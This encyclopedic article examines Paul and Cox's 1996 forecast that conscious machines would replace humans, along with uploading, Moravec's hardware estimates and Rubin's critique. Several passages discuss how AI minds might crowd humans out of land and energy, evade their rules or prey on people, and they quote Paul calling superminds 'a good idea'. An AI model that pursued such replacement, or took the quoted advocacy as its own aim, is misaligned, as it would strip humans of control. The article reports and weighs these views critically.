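# Beyond Humanity (1996): Gregory Paul and Earl Cox's forecast that machine minds would replace humans

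## What is Beyond Humanity, and what did it predict?

*Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* is a 1996 book by Gregory S. Paul, a dinosaur researcher and illustrator, and Earl D. Cox, a software entrepreneur. Paul and Cox forecast that conscious minds running on computers and robots would surpass and replace humans in the 21st century. They also said people could survive the change by moving their minds into machines. They called the whole process cyberevolution, meaning the evolution of minds through technology instead of genes.

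### The authors and the book

Paul, born in 1954, has worked freelance throughout his career and has no degree in paleontology. From 1977 to 1984 he worked informally with the paleontologist Robert Bakker at Johns Hopkins University. His drawings showed dinosaurs as quick, warm-blooded and sometimes feathered, and helped replace the older picture of them as sluggish reptiles. He wrote and illustrated *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World* (1988) and is credited as dinosaur specialist on the film *Jurassic Park*. He later also wrote about religion and society.

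Cox came from business computing. In an author profile on the self-publishing site Blurb, he describes himself as a classical philologist who has founded and run three software companies since 1972. He specialised in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a heating controller can treat a room as 0.7 warm rather than either warm or cold. In 1996 he headed the Metus Systems Group, and his clients included American Express, Motorola and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Paul was a student of evolution and Cox a programmer, but neither was a neuroscientist by profession, though the forecast relies just as heavily on neuroscience.

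Charles River Media, of Rockland, Massachusetts, published the book as a $20.95 paperback. Open Library lists 487 pages, including eleven of bibliography. The publisher announced the book in a press release on 12 November 1996, which Enigl forwarded to a mailing list the same day (*Reverse Engineering of God*, 1996). The release placed the book "in the tradition of Future Shock and Silent Spring", an odd comparison because Alvin Toffler and Rachel Carson wrote those books as warnings, while Paul and Cox largely welcomed the future they predicted.

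Beyond Humanity was most likely published in October 1996, though catalogues give different dates. Goodreads and the German bookseller Schweitzer list 1 October and Books.org lists 15 October, with no evidence to settle which day is right. The Books.org blurb ends with "Pub: 3/96", which would mean March. That may have been a target the publisher missed, since a Charles River Media press release from 12 November 1996 still presents the book as new. The release also describes it as already on sale in most bookstores, so the 1997 date that Author Wars, a bibliographic site, gives for a hardcover is too late for the first printing. The 1997 entry has the same ISBN and price as the 1996 paperback, so it is probably an error, not a second edition.

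### Conscious machines, uploading and nanotechnology

Three ideas run through the predictions, and all three need some explaining.

Consciousness here means inner experience, such as how it feels to see red or to be in pain, as distinct from the ability to sort red objects from green ones or to pull a hand off a stove. It seems at least conceivable that a machine could have the ability without the experience. Paul and Cox were therefore making two forecasts, that machines would outperform people and that they would be conscious. Anyone can test the first by comparing machines with people on a task, but there is no agreed way to test the second.

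The best-known proposal for such a check is the mathematician Alan Turing's test, in which a person types questions to two hidden parties, one human and one a computer. The computer passes if the questioner cannot reliably tell which is which. Critics reply that a good imitation of a thinking person's answers does not show that the computer is thinking. Lombardo (2023), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of forecasts about computers, asks whether we would be justified in denying that a computer was conscious if it had a human-looking body, could meet our eyes and talk about its inner life, and we still could not tell it from a person. Lombardo also suspects that consciousness comes in degrees, from spiders up through rabbits and chimpanzees to people. If so, there may never be a particular year in which conscious machines arrive, and the question of whether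 they are conscious may instead become harder to dismiss over a long period.

Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a machine. Writers in the 1990s often said "downloading" for the same thing, and Charles River Media's publicist wrote of brains "down loaded into receptacles". The procedure exists only as a proposal, and it has roughly three steps:

- Somebody maps the brain in fine detail. The critic Charles Rubin, in his 2003 essay for The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, describes a map made synapse by synapse, a synapse being the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another.
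- Engineers turn the map into some combination of hardware and software that works as that particular brain works. This is a brain emulation.
- They run it. If the copy is good enough, the machine now has the person's memories, thoughts, feelings and sense of identity.

The appeal is that brains age, while a computer's owner can repair it, replace its parts and keep backups. But the procedure would copy a mind rather than move it, and might leave the original person in an intact brain, still mortal. The promise of survival therefore depends on a philosophical question, whether the copy is that person or only somebody very like them.

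Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects and machines atom by atom or molecule by molecule. It is far more ambitious than ordinary industrial nanotechnology, which makes very small features and particles but does not place individual atoms to order. The engineer Eric Drexler was its main advocate in the 1980s and 1990s. Writers who expected machine minds hoped it would provide a new kind of computer once silicon chips could shrink no further, as well as control over matter in general. In the future that Rubin describes and rejects, for example, machine minds use nanotechnology to rebuild the world at the atomic scale.

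### The predictions

Some of the forecast's wording comes from Paul and Cox, and some comes from their publisher. The press release that Enigl forwarded lists selling points in the publisher's words, followed by two paragraphs from Chapter 1, which Paul and Cox titled "Down the Yellow Brick Road". Rubin quoted other lines from the book in The New Atlantis. The publisher's wording should be read separately from the book's because publicists have reasons to make predicted events sound close. In the table, "loosely dated" means that the wording ties the event to a period but not to a year.

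| Prediction | Wording | Whose words | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine minds replace human intelligence | "the replacement of human intelligence by cyber-intelligence" | Publisher, in Enigl | Loosely dated: probably "within the lifespan of many who are alive today" |
| The 21st century is unlike the 20th | "nothing like this one, nor any forecast so far" | Book, in Enigl | Loosely dated: "the next century" |
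| Computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology combine | "the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life itself" | Book, in Enigl | Loosely dated, if "the next century" in the sentence before covers it |
| People copy their minds and escape death | "can be replicated for the purposes of personal immortality" | Book, in Enigl | Undated |
| Biological humans lose their place on Earth | "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism" | Book, in The New Atlantis | Undated |
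| Humanity outlasts its bodies | what ends is "only its physical existence as a biological life form" | Book, in The New Atlantis | Undated |
| Human minds mingle in computer networks | "the direct co-mingling of human consciousness in electronic computer systems" | Publisher, in Enigl | Undated |
| Robots evolve and change society | "the evolution of robotics and its effect on society" | Publisher, in Enigl | Undated |
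| Religion faces a new future | "the future of religion in the 21st century" | Publisher, in Enigl | Loosely dated |

No calendar year appears in the press release or in Rubin's quotations. The closest thing to a deadline is the publisher's phrase about lifespans, which covers a wide range of dates. Somebody who was 40 in 1996 and lives to 80 will die in 2036, while a child born in 1996 who lives to the same age will die in 2076. Either could be among the "many who are alive today", and the word "probably" makes the claim looser still. Even so, by the publisher's wording, the forecast will have failed if human intelligence is still in charge in 2100, when almost everyone who was alive in 1996 will be dead.

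The publisher named robots and religion as a subject of the book but did not say whether Paul and Cox expected faith to fade, adapt or lose its hold once technology could offer immortality. In its press release, the publisher promised a "realistic, often irreverent" treatment of religion and suggested that shops shelve the book under Religion as well as under science, computing and AI, so the theme was evidently more than an aside.

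The lines that Rubin quotes are bleaker than the sales copy. Paul and Cox describe the present as a brief interlude between a long age of "low-tech humanity" and an age in which humans have been transcended. In ecology, a niche is the way of life and the resources that support a species, and a species that loses its niche to a competitor dies out. Applied to people, this is a prediction of extinction. In the next sentence, Paul and Cox soften it by saying that humanity will survive in some form without the body. The two claims can both be true only if uploading works and the uploaded copies count as human.

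Paul spelled out this combination nineteen years later in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?* (Paul, 2015), a short piece for the website Edge. He again expected conscious machines to surpass people and take over the planet, and again advised people to upload to avoid becoming obsolete. He added that nobody need fear enslavement, because humans would be too inept for smart robots to bother exploiting. He also hoped that the living world would recover once intelligence no longer needed billions of human bodies. Paul wrote the piece alone, so we cannot infer from it what the book contains on these points. It is also vaguer about timing than the 1996 publicity. Paul wrote only that the necessary technology would "eventually" become common, and he allowed that it might never work.

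### The dates of Vinge and Moravec

Other writers of the 1990s gave dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to surpass humanity "in mind and body" in about fifty years, or around 2044, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), and he repeated the figure in a 1995 article, *Bodies, Robots, Minds*. He predicted four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with the brain power of a reptile from 2000, a mammal from 2010, a primate from 2020 and a human from 2030. The two men's dates differ partly because they were forecasting different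 events. Vinge would have counted any intelligence greater than a human's, including a computer network that "woke up", a person closely linked to a computer or a biologically improved brain, while Moravec meant a machine that could also see, move and handle things better than people do. The lifespan phrase in the publicity for *Beyond Humanity* is vague enough to fit both dates, so it is the least informative of the three forecasts as well as the least likely to be proved wrong.

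They also differed over what would become of ordinary people. Vinge thought the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence appeared, and he listed physical extinction as one of several possibilities. In his 1994 paper, Moravec described a milder middle period around 2050, when people live in comfortable retirement on taxes from fully automated companies and stay in control because only humans can vote. But in *Mind Children* (1988), he had already written of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", in a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted directly above the lines from Paul and Cox.

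## Why did Paul and Cox expect machines to replace people?

Paul and Cox's argument that machines would replace people has five premises. They state some of these in the book, but others need filling in from Paul's later writing.

1. The mind is wholly physical. In the lines from Chapter 1 that Enigl forwarded, Paul and Cox call the mind and conscious thought "exclusively natural and physical in origin and nature".
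2. People can understand and copy whatever is physical. Paul and Cox go on to call the mind's basic processes knowable and replicable.
3. Computing power grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, while neuroscience supplies the design for a mind and nanotechnology the means to build one. Chapter 1 has the three fields advancing rapidly and combining, with no rate attached. Paul (2009), in *The First Major Upgrade of the Human Brain*, a short piece for Edge, put the doubling time for computers at a year or two.
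4. Evolution speeds up, and technology is its next stage. Paul wrote in 2009 that biological and technological evolution have both accelerated, because the ability to use information builds on itself. According to a blurb for *Beyond Humanity*, Darwin failed to appreciate how far the evolution of technology would change our minds.
5. A fitter competitor takes over its rival's niche. This is the prediction about a "better and more competitive organism" that Rubin quoted in The New Atlantis.

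Rubin also tells a longer story, which begins with the Big Bang and ends with a few surviving humans in something like zoos. He combines the ideas of several writers, including Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Paul and Cox, and does not say who believed which part. His summary is therefore not evidence that the zoos are in *Beyond Humanity*, though they may be.

### A physical mind

Physicalism is the view that thought and consciousness are wholly physical processes. It rules out the old objection that machines can't think because thinking needs a soul, which Lombardo lists among the objections Turing considered. But something can be physical and still be beyond our ability to build, as the Sun is, so a physicalist can consistently expect conscious machines in thirty years, in three thousand, or never.

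Physicalism also doesn't show that a computer could have a mind. For that, Paul and Cox need functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller identifies this as an assumption behind uploading. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), he explains that the philosopher John Searle thought the mind might depend on special causal powers of the organic brain. Similarly, digestion is entirely physical, but a computer model of a stomach can't digest food.

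Another philosopher, Ned Block, imagined giving every person in China strict instructions so that together they reproduced the workings of a brain. If functionalism is true, the population would then have a mind of its own, in addition to its members' minds. Hauskeller agrees that this looks absurd but does not think it refutes functionalism, because nobody has tried it.

The best defence of Paul and Cox is that nobody has found anything special about nerve tissue. Lombardo makes this argument and adds that even if the brain relies on a process no computer can carry out, as the physicist Roger Penrose argued, engineers might still build another device that uses it. This is a reasonable defence of conscious machines in general, but it gives less support to a forecast based on the progress of ordinary computers. By 2015, Paul was listing as presumptions both that minds obey physics and that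 they can run on other materials.

### The hardware calculation

Of the three fields that Paul and Cox combined, only computing had a growth rate that was easy to plot. The calculation below shows how forecasters of the time used that rate to predict a date. Its figures come from Moravec and others, not from *Beyond Humanity*.

Suppose that a desktop computer in 1996 runs 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS), and that matching a brain takes a million times more, or 100 million MIPS. Computer speed would have to double about twenty times to close the gap. If it doubles every 18 months, the rate the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that takes 30 years, until 2026. If it doubles every 24 months, that takes 40 years, until 2036. The slower rate matches the one in Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), a thousandfold improvement in machine calculation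 every twenty years.

The starting figure is generous. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that an expensive workstation could do 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s. Starting from a desktop with a tenth of that power would add five to seven years.

The figure for the brain needs more scrutiny. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked it out from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

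- The retina picks out edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this once at one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec's paper also gives figures of 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume multiplies the retina's computing rate by only 1,000, which lowers the estimate a hundredfold, to 1 million MIPS.

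Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, reached a figure a hundred times higher than Moravec's. He assumed the outer layer of the brain has about 100 million small columns of neurons with 100 trillion links between them, each carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful computation a brain does. He also conceded that his own figure could be too high or too low, since the retina might be more or less efficient than other brain tissue.

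| Basis of the brain estimate | MIPS needed | Doublings from 100 MIPS | Date at 18 months | Date at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled up by neurons | 1 million | 13.3 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Retina scaled up by volume | 100 million | 19.9 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Signals between columns | 10 billion | 26.6 | 2036 | 2049 |

A hundredfold error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by only ten to thirteen years, which is the method's main strength. Even someone who doesn't know whether matching the brain takes 1 million MIPS or 10 billion can expect the hardware within the lifetime of a child born in 1996, if the doubling continues.

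Moravec's record shows that the date can still slip. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from the late 1970s, he estimated that brains were a million times more powerful than computers and thought the gap could close in ten years. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, he equated a brain with a million personal computers. In 1998 he still used a factor of one million. Computers had improved greatly, but he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 1 million MIPS in the 1970s to 10 million in the 1980s and 100 million in the 1990s.

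Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power as chip components shrink, might also stop holding. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, class it as a non-causal model, one that extends a trend without explaining what drives it. They still found it hard to think of ways the trend would have broken while technological civilisation lasted. Past experience also supported Moravec on this point. In the mid-1970s, engineers gave detailed reasons why chips would soon stop improving, but progress then sped up.

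### From hardware to a mind

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and Moravec's adviser, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) made a more careful version of this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Moravec had shown that progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition kept pace with faster machines. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, which a faster chip does not increase. Moravec answered that biological evolution had produced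 intelligence in at most a billion billion survival experiments, many of which engineers had already retraced, so a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough. Hanson wanted to know how many trials remained and what each would cost, since the argument cannot be used to predict a date without those numbers.

Moravec's paper contains a better reply, which is that faster hardware can change how people get their software. On common computers of about 10 MIPS, programs read printed text using detectors that programmers had built by hand for the parts of each letter. Past 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. If that pattern held for harder tasks, programmers would not need to understand a skill before a machine could acquire it, but they would still need suitable examples and a way to tell the machine when it was right.

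Paul and Cox thought the program could also come from the brain itself. If neuroscientists could work out the brain's design, engineers could copy it without first having a theory of intelligence. Moravec thought this would be very slow because examining a working brain is tedious, although he allowed that new instruments might help. It would probably also need more computing power than his figure of 100 million MIPS, which is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. That figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought too few to simulate a real one.

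The argument of *Beyond Humanity* has a problem if a designed mind needs less hardware than a faithful copy of a brain. In that case, the machines that threaten to replace people could well arrive before the copying technology that is supposed to save them.

### Intelligent behaviour and consciousness

A machine might outperform people at everything and still have no inner experience, so its performance alone cannot prove that it is conscious. The usual reply is that we cannot directly observe other people's experience either. We infer it from what they say and do, so a machine that behaved the same way would seem to deserve the same conclusion. Rubin includes this step in his composite, and Lombardo's imagined face-to-face meeting with a humanlike robot also depends on it. But we have more reason to make the inference about people, because each of us knows from our own case that a human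 brain can produce experience, and other people have the same sort of brain. A machine may have a very different structure, and may have learned from people how to talk about feelings. Lombardo reports that Kurzweil expects computers to gradually persuade us they are conscious, helped by their familiarity with the philosophical arguments against machine consciousness, but a machine could learn to do that whether or not it felt anything.

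A brain emulation would have a stronger claim to being conscious, because it would reproduce the organisation of something already known to be conscious. Hauskeller treats this as an empirical question that we could settle by making an accurate emulation and seeing what happens. It is hard to see what an observer would look for, because an accurate emulation would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was, just as the person it copies would.

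Paul and Cox's forecast that machines will replace people doesn't depend much on whether machines are conscious, since a machine with no experience could still take over jobs, land and energy. Consciousness matters more to their promise that humanity will outlast its bodies, because if the copies were unconscious, nobody would be left to benefit from surviving.

### Is technology the next stage of evolution?

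Evolution was Paul's own subject, but it is the weaker half of the argument. In 2009 he ranked the coming replacement of humanity with the Cambrian explosion and the extinction of the dinosaurs, as events in an accelerating series. Armstrong and his co-authors warn about forecasters who group very different events together and extend the pattern. They write that forecasters rarely justify the grouping beyond saying that the events look similar. Their example is Kurzweil, who put biological evolution, technology and computing into one category, and Paul did much the same.

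Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing the pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. A good example comes from Paul's own field. No law of acceleration made the asteroid hit at the end of the Cretaceous, and if it had missed, large-brained mammals might have appeared much later or not at all.

Paul attributes the acceleration to how people share knowledge: they can pass on a useful technique within a generation, while genes spread slowly. In *After Life*, Moravec likewise describes modern technology rediscovering in years what took biological evolution millions of years. This is a good reason to expect fast technical change but not, on its own, to expect a new species of machine to displace its makers.

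To replace people, machines would have to evolve by selection, which needs variation, inheritance and competition for resources. Engineers provide variation by constantly producing different designs. Machines can also pass on learned skills more fully than animals can. An animal's skills mostly die with it, but as Moravec noted, a company can train a speech program for years and then ship every copy "fully educated".

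The analogy fails on competition, because the machines of the 1990s competed for customers. Buyers decided which designs got copied, much as farmers decide which cattle breed, and this favours machines that are useful to people. Machines would become rivals in Paul and Cox's sense only once they could obtain energy, materials and factories, and make more of themselves, without anyone's approval. In Moravec's timetable, robots start to design their own successors in the 2030s at the earliest, and even that would not give them control of a factory.

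Machines that were better than people at everything would not necessarily replace them, either. Moravec expected the automated companies that pay for everyone's retirement to be far more capable than people and still answer to them. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, these companies get most of their income from human customers and can be legally fined or closed down. He wanted designers to build obedience to the law into the machines, along with "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies suppress rogue ones. He admitted that robots would sometimes find creative interpretations of their rules. His scheme may well be too hopeful, but it is coherent.

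Ecology gives mixed support as well. Competitors displace each other when they need the same scarce resources. Humans have not replaced ants, despite being much cleverer, but they have driven out many large animals whose land they wanted. Machines don't need food, but they might need land and energy, so whether they would replace humans depends largely on how much they need and who controls the supply.

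The best reply is that competition among people could lead to their replacement even if the machines wanted nothing. If companies and armies that hand more decisions to machines beat those that hand over fewer, people may give up control step by step even though most would prefer to keep it. Paul came close to this argument in 2009, when he argued that producing superintelligent minds should be much faster than raising and educating people, and that a ban would work about as well as the war on drugs. Rubin finds "if we don't, they will" arguments weak. He points to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity.

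A novel is weak evidence that a real society could do this. But Rubin only has to show that refusal is possible, while Paul has to show that it would fail. The comparison with drugs holds only if machine minds become cheap and easy to make in secret. Paul expected this, and in 2015 he compared them to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1901 but hobbyists now build in garages.

Machines could also replace people without any contest between them. Paul and Cox ask why people who could join their minds to machines would not "discard the human form" and live for ever (p. 21, quoted by Hauskeller). Paul described the steps in 2009. Doctors would first use implants to replace damaged parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Healthy people would then buy implants as upgrades. Eventually the implants would outperform the original brain, and it would make less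 and less sense to go on thinking with what Paul called "the old biological clunker". The philosopher David Chalmers similarly wrote in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

Chalmers's claim applies only to people who see a need to keep up with machines. Paul predicted only that most humans would choose to become robotic. Even if he was right and the uploaded copies were the same people as the originals, some biological humans would remain. Whether they could keep land and energy would again depend on what the machine minds needed and who made the rules.

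## How was the book received, and what did its main critic object?

There is little record of how *Beyond Humanity* was received. The earliest evidence is the November 1996 press release, which Enigl forwarded to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology. The release included one endorsement, from Lee Kent Hempfling, chief executive of Neutronics Technologies Corporation, who expected to refer to the book "many times". Publishers choose their endorsements, so this is little evidence of independent opinion.

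Tom Easton reviewed the book in the May 1997 issue of *Analog Science Fiction and Fact*, according to the index at Author Wars. In *The Reference Library*, Easton (1999) reviewed Moravec's book *Robot* and was "inclined to side with Moravec". He thought science-fiction readers would find such ideas enchanting and others terrifying. That review does not mention Paul and Cox, so we cannot infer his opinion of their book from it.

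Few scholarly citations of the book have been found. Hauskeller quoted it in 2012, and the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity lists it in a bibliography with only the Amazon blurb as comment. Thirty Goodreads users have marked it as a book they want to read, and its only rating on Open Library is five stars. Cox calls the book "multiple award-winning" in his Blurb profile but doesn't name an award.

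The book's absence from one survey is more telling. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a movement that presented religious hopes in scientific terms. Its members feel trapped in mortal bodies and expect to escape into machines, in a glorious new world of computation. That description fits Paul and Cox well, but Geraci and Robinson credit the movement mainly to Moravec and Kurzweil, and they list Vinge and Drexler, but not Paul or Cox, as minor contributors.

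### Rubin's essay

The book's main critic was Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, whose essay appeared in the first issue of The New Atlantis in spring 2003. Rubin called writers who welcome the replacement of humans by machines "extinctionists". He asked whether anyone should want their technology to succeed, and did not try to show that it would fail. To bet on failure, he wrote, is to bet that we already understand the limits of human ingenuity.

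Rubin's essay opens with a passage from Moravec and then one from Paul and Cox, but Paul and Cox play little part in the rest. Rubin quotes only one more full line from their book: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." The complaint about insistent bodily drives and the robot with a trillion limbs come from Moravec, and the enthusiasm for virtual sex comes from Kurzweil. The philosopher John Messerly (2016), in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"*, describes the essay as an attack on Kurzweil and Moravec and leaves out Paul and Cox. Messerly restates Rubin's objections without answering them, and the only reply on his page is a comment from an unnamed reader.

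Rubin also shortens the book's wording. He writes that the extinctionists predict the "end of humanity … as a biological life form", but Paul and Cox had written that this was not the end of humanity, only of its physical existence. Rubin quotes the full sentence at the top of his essay, so he wasn't hiding it, but his shortened version implies that minds in machines would not be human, which is the main point in dispute.

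### Would the machine be you?

Moravec thought an upload would be the same person as the original because he believed that a person is a pattern of activity and survives wherever the pattern does, a view called pattern identity. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is jelly." Paul and Cox's promise of personal immortality requires something like this view.

Moravec pointed out that our bodies change greatly over a lifetime and we remain ourselves. Rubin answers that those changes matter. A person has different longings and duties at 45 than at 16, partly because the body has aged. An upload would change far more, since it would think faster, never forget anything and have different senses. Rubin compares the upload to an adult and the original to the baby that adult cannot remember being. He concludes that uploading may well be the death of the self.

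The comparison helps Moravec, because nobody thinks babies die by growing up. If a person can survive that much change, they might survive a better memory too. Most of the changes that worry Rubin would also come from later upgrades, not from the transfer. An upload could run at ordinary speed, forget things and have a simulated body that gets tired. On its first day, it would resemble the original much more than a 45-year-old resembles their teenage self.

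Rubin could reply that a single living body connects the baby to the adult, and uploading breaks that connection. Some philosophers think the body is what makes someone the same person over time. Steven Luper (2022), for example, defends an animalist account, on which we are organisms, and this would make even a perfect upload somebody else.

Pattern identity also has trouble with duplicates, a problem that Rubin doesn't raise. Suppose a company scans Ann's brain and runs two copies. Each preserves her pattern, so each should be Ann. But one copy can be deleted while the other carries on, so they are two people, and two people can't both be identical to one. A defender can reply that Ann has two futures and that having a future is what she should care about. This is coherent, but it gives up the claim that she and her copy are the same person. The gradual route that Paul described in 2009,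 with implants replacing the brain piece by piece, avoids the problem because there is only ever one Ann. An animalist would still object that Ann no longer exists once the organism is gone.

Rubin's best evidence comes from Moravec, who called uploading only a "temporary defense" against the worst aspects of death. Moravec expected competition to force uploads to replace parts of themselves until their old memories and interests were, at best, in "a dusty archive". His concession is also a problem for Paul and Cox. If more competitive successors can crowd out biological humans, they can also crowd out an upload that refuses to change. Lasting personal immortality would therefore require protection from the same competition that Paul and Cox's forecast relies on.

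Humanity could also survive in a looser sense, even if no individual did. Machines could inherit our languages and knowledge as children do. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, finds the same hope in earlier writers, who thought machines might extend humankind's reach beyond the extinction of the species. In this sense, Paul and Cox could be right about humanity even if every human alive today dies, though this would not satisfy readers drawn to the book by the prospect of immortality.

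### Can we judge a world without humans?

Rubin doubts that we can say whether the machines' world would be better than ours. A distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world. We would be just as lost among machine minds. The promised benefits, such as immortality and perfect health, appeal to us because our bodies are limited, and beings without those limits might not value them. We also can't count on such beings to bring back the dead, as Moravec hoped, since love and curiosity are human traits.

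If human standards can't show that the machine world would be good, they can't show that it would be bad either, yet Rubin calls the vision "a dangerous delusion". Fear of a world we don't understand isn't evidence that it would be bad. An argument for caution would be stronger. Nobody could undo the replacement of humanity, so the people who want it should have to show that it would be good, and our ignorance counts against them.

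Paul later made a case that didn't depend on understanding machine minds. In 2015 he wrote that diseases had killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children born so far, which is terrible in ordinary human terms. The reader who commented on Messerly's page made a similar point, calling Rubin "a bit Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. Praising the human condition is easier for people who are comfortable in a rich country than for those who are sick or poor. Rubin had accused the extinctionists of the same narrowness. He asked whether the "we" who would become software included a Chinese peasant, and thought that at best they foresaw a world that people like themselves would enjoy.

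Paul's figure strongly supports vaccines and clean water, but those keep children alive as humans. To support replacement, he would have to show that medicine can't do enough, or that death at any age is bad enough to justify giving up the body. "First we suffer, then we die" suggests the second argument. Rubin answers that love, courage and charity are inseparable from our finitude. This is plausible for courage, which needs danger, but less so for love. Uploads might still need courage, since Kurzweil expected security to use about half of the machine world's computing power.

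### Does evolution tell us to step aside?

Rubin writes that nothing in evolutionary theory suggests that we have an obligation to commit suicide. He is right, because the theory explains which organisms survive, not which ones deserve to. But his objection applies better to his composite extinctionist than to the book. The lines he quotes from Paul and Cox predict that machines will crowd humans out, but contain no call to help them do so.

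Paul came closer to the view Rubin criticizes in 2015, when he called the development of artificial superminds "a good idea". He argued that species come and go, so trying to preserve humans indefinitely is a "static conservation project", and that there is no reason to presume *Homo sapiens* deserves exceptional protection. The philosopher Eric Dietrich uses a similar premise in *After The Humans Are Gone*, published in Philosophy Now, where he says that 99.9% of all the species that ever lived are extinct, so ours will probably follow. Rubin accepts that humanity won't last forever but denies that this is a reason to hasten its end, just as the certainty of death is no reason for a doctor to stop treating patients.

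Paul's argument also conflicts with his hope that the biosphere will recover once billions of human bodies are gone. If the turnover of species excuses the loss of humans, it excuses the loss of rainforests too. His better argument is that humans are badly designed and gravely damage the planet, and that their successors could be conscious and more capable. That is a moral argument and doesn't depend on evolution, though it does depend on the machines being conscious.

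Rubin admires Butler's machine-breakers but does not propose to copy them. He thinks computers are too useful for anyone to limit their power, and he would rather teach people to value what is distinctive about human life, so that replacement tempts them less. Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal were more pessimistic. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, they thought people could probably control the reproduction of machines only by giving up technological development altogether. Rubin lists commercial, military and medical incentives that will keep the research going, and a better appreciation of courage and charity seems unlikely to outweigh them.

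### Would the machines be kind?

Moravec expected our "mind children" to treat us as parents, but Rubin asks why they wouldn't prey on us, given that human moral restraint is part of human biology. Rubin's objection is to Moravec, and even he was less sentimental than it suggests. Easton reports that *Robot* predicted some machines would evolve into predators and consume others, including robots that carried transferred human minds.

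In the lines Rubin quotes, Paul and Cox say that the new organism will be better and more competitive, but not that it will be kind. Paul later said that smart robots would find humans too inept to enslave. This is little reassurance, because people who are useless to the machines may still be obstacles to them.

A better reason for hope is that machine minds might start out with human values, especially if they were once human. Rubin is not persuaded. He says we still have old brain structures because evolution builds on what is already there, whereas minds that redesign themselves could discard anything they liked. But being able to discard a value is not a reason to do it. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her children would refuse because she loves them, and a mind that started out kind would have the same sort of reason to stay kind.

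Competition could still eliminate kindness, without any mind choosing to give it up, if ruthless machines took energy and materials from kind ones. Rubin's objection therefore applies to Paul and Cox after all, and it becomes more serious the fiercer the competition they predict.

### What Paul and Cox said later

In 2015 Paul still expected laws against machine minds to be futile, and he compared the debate about them to "pretty useless" nineteenth-century discussions of powered flight. The comparison supports his view less than he thought. Governments did not prevent flight, but they do decide who may fly, in what and where, and those rules have made flying much safer.

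Cox's later remarks are less detailed. A biography on the ebook site Everand, *Earl Cox*, describes him as the founder and president of Scianta Intelligence, with an interest in "the redefinition of the machine mind". Neither that biography nor his Blurb profile mentions whether he still expected machines to replace people.

Others have since defended replacement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable, and encouraged people to think positively about it. Some who hope to go beyond biology reject a label like Rubin's. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false.

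## How do the predictions look in December 2026?

After thirty years, none of the nine predictions has plainly failed or fully come true. Most have no date, and the rest have deadlines decades away.

| Prediction | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine minds replace human intelligence | Still open | Machines excel at some mathematics but fall short in ordinary research work |
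| The 21st century is unlike the 20th | Too vague | There is no agreed way to measure the difference |
| Computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology combine | Partly met | Computing advanced enormously, but AI arrived without the expected combination |
| People copy their minds and escape death | Still open | Researchers have mapped a fly's brain but not a person's |
| Biological humans lose their place on Earth | Still open | There are more people than in 1996, and they still control land and energy |
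| Humanity outlasts its bodies | Still open | This depends on uploading |
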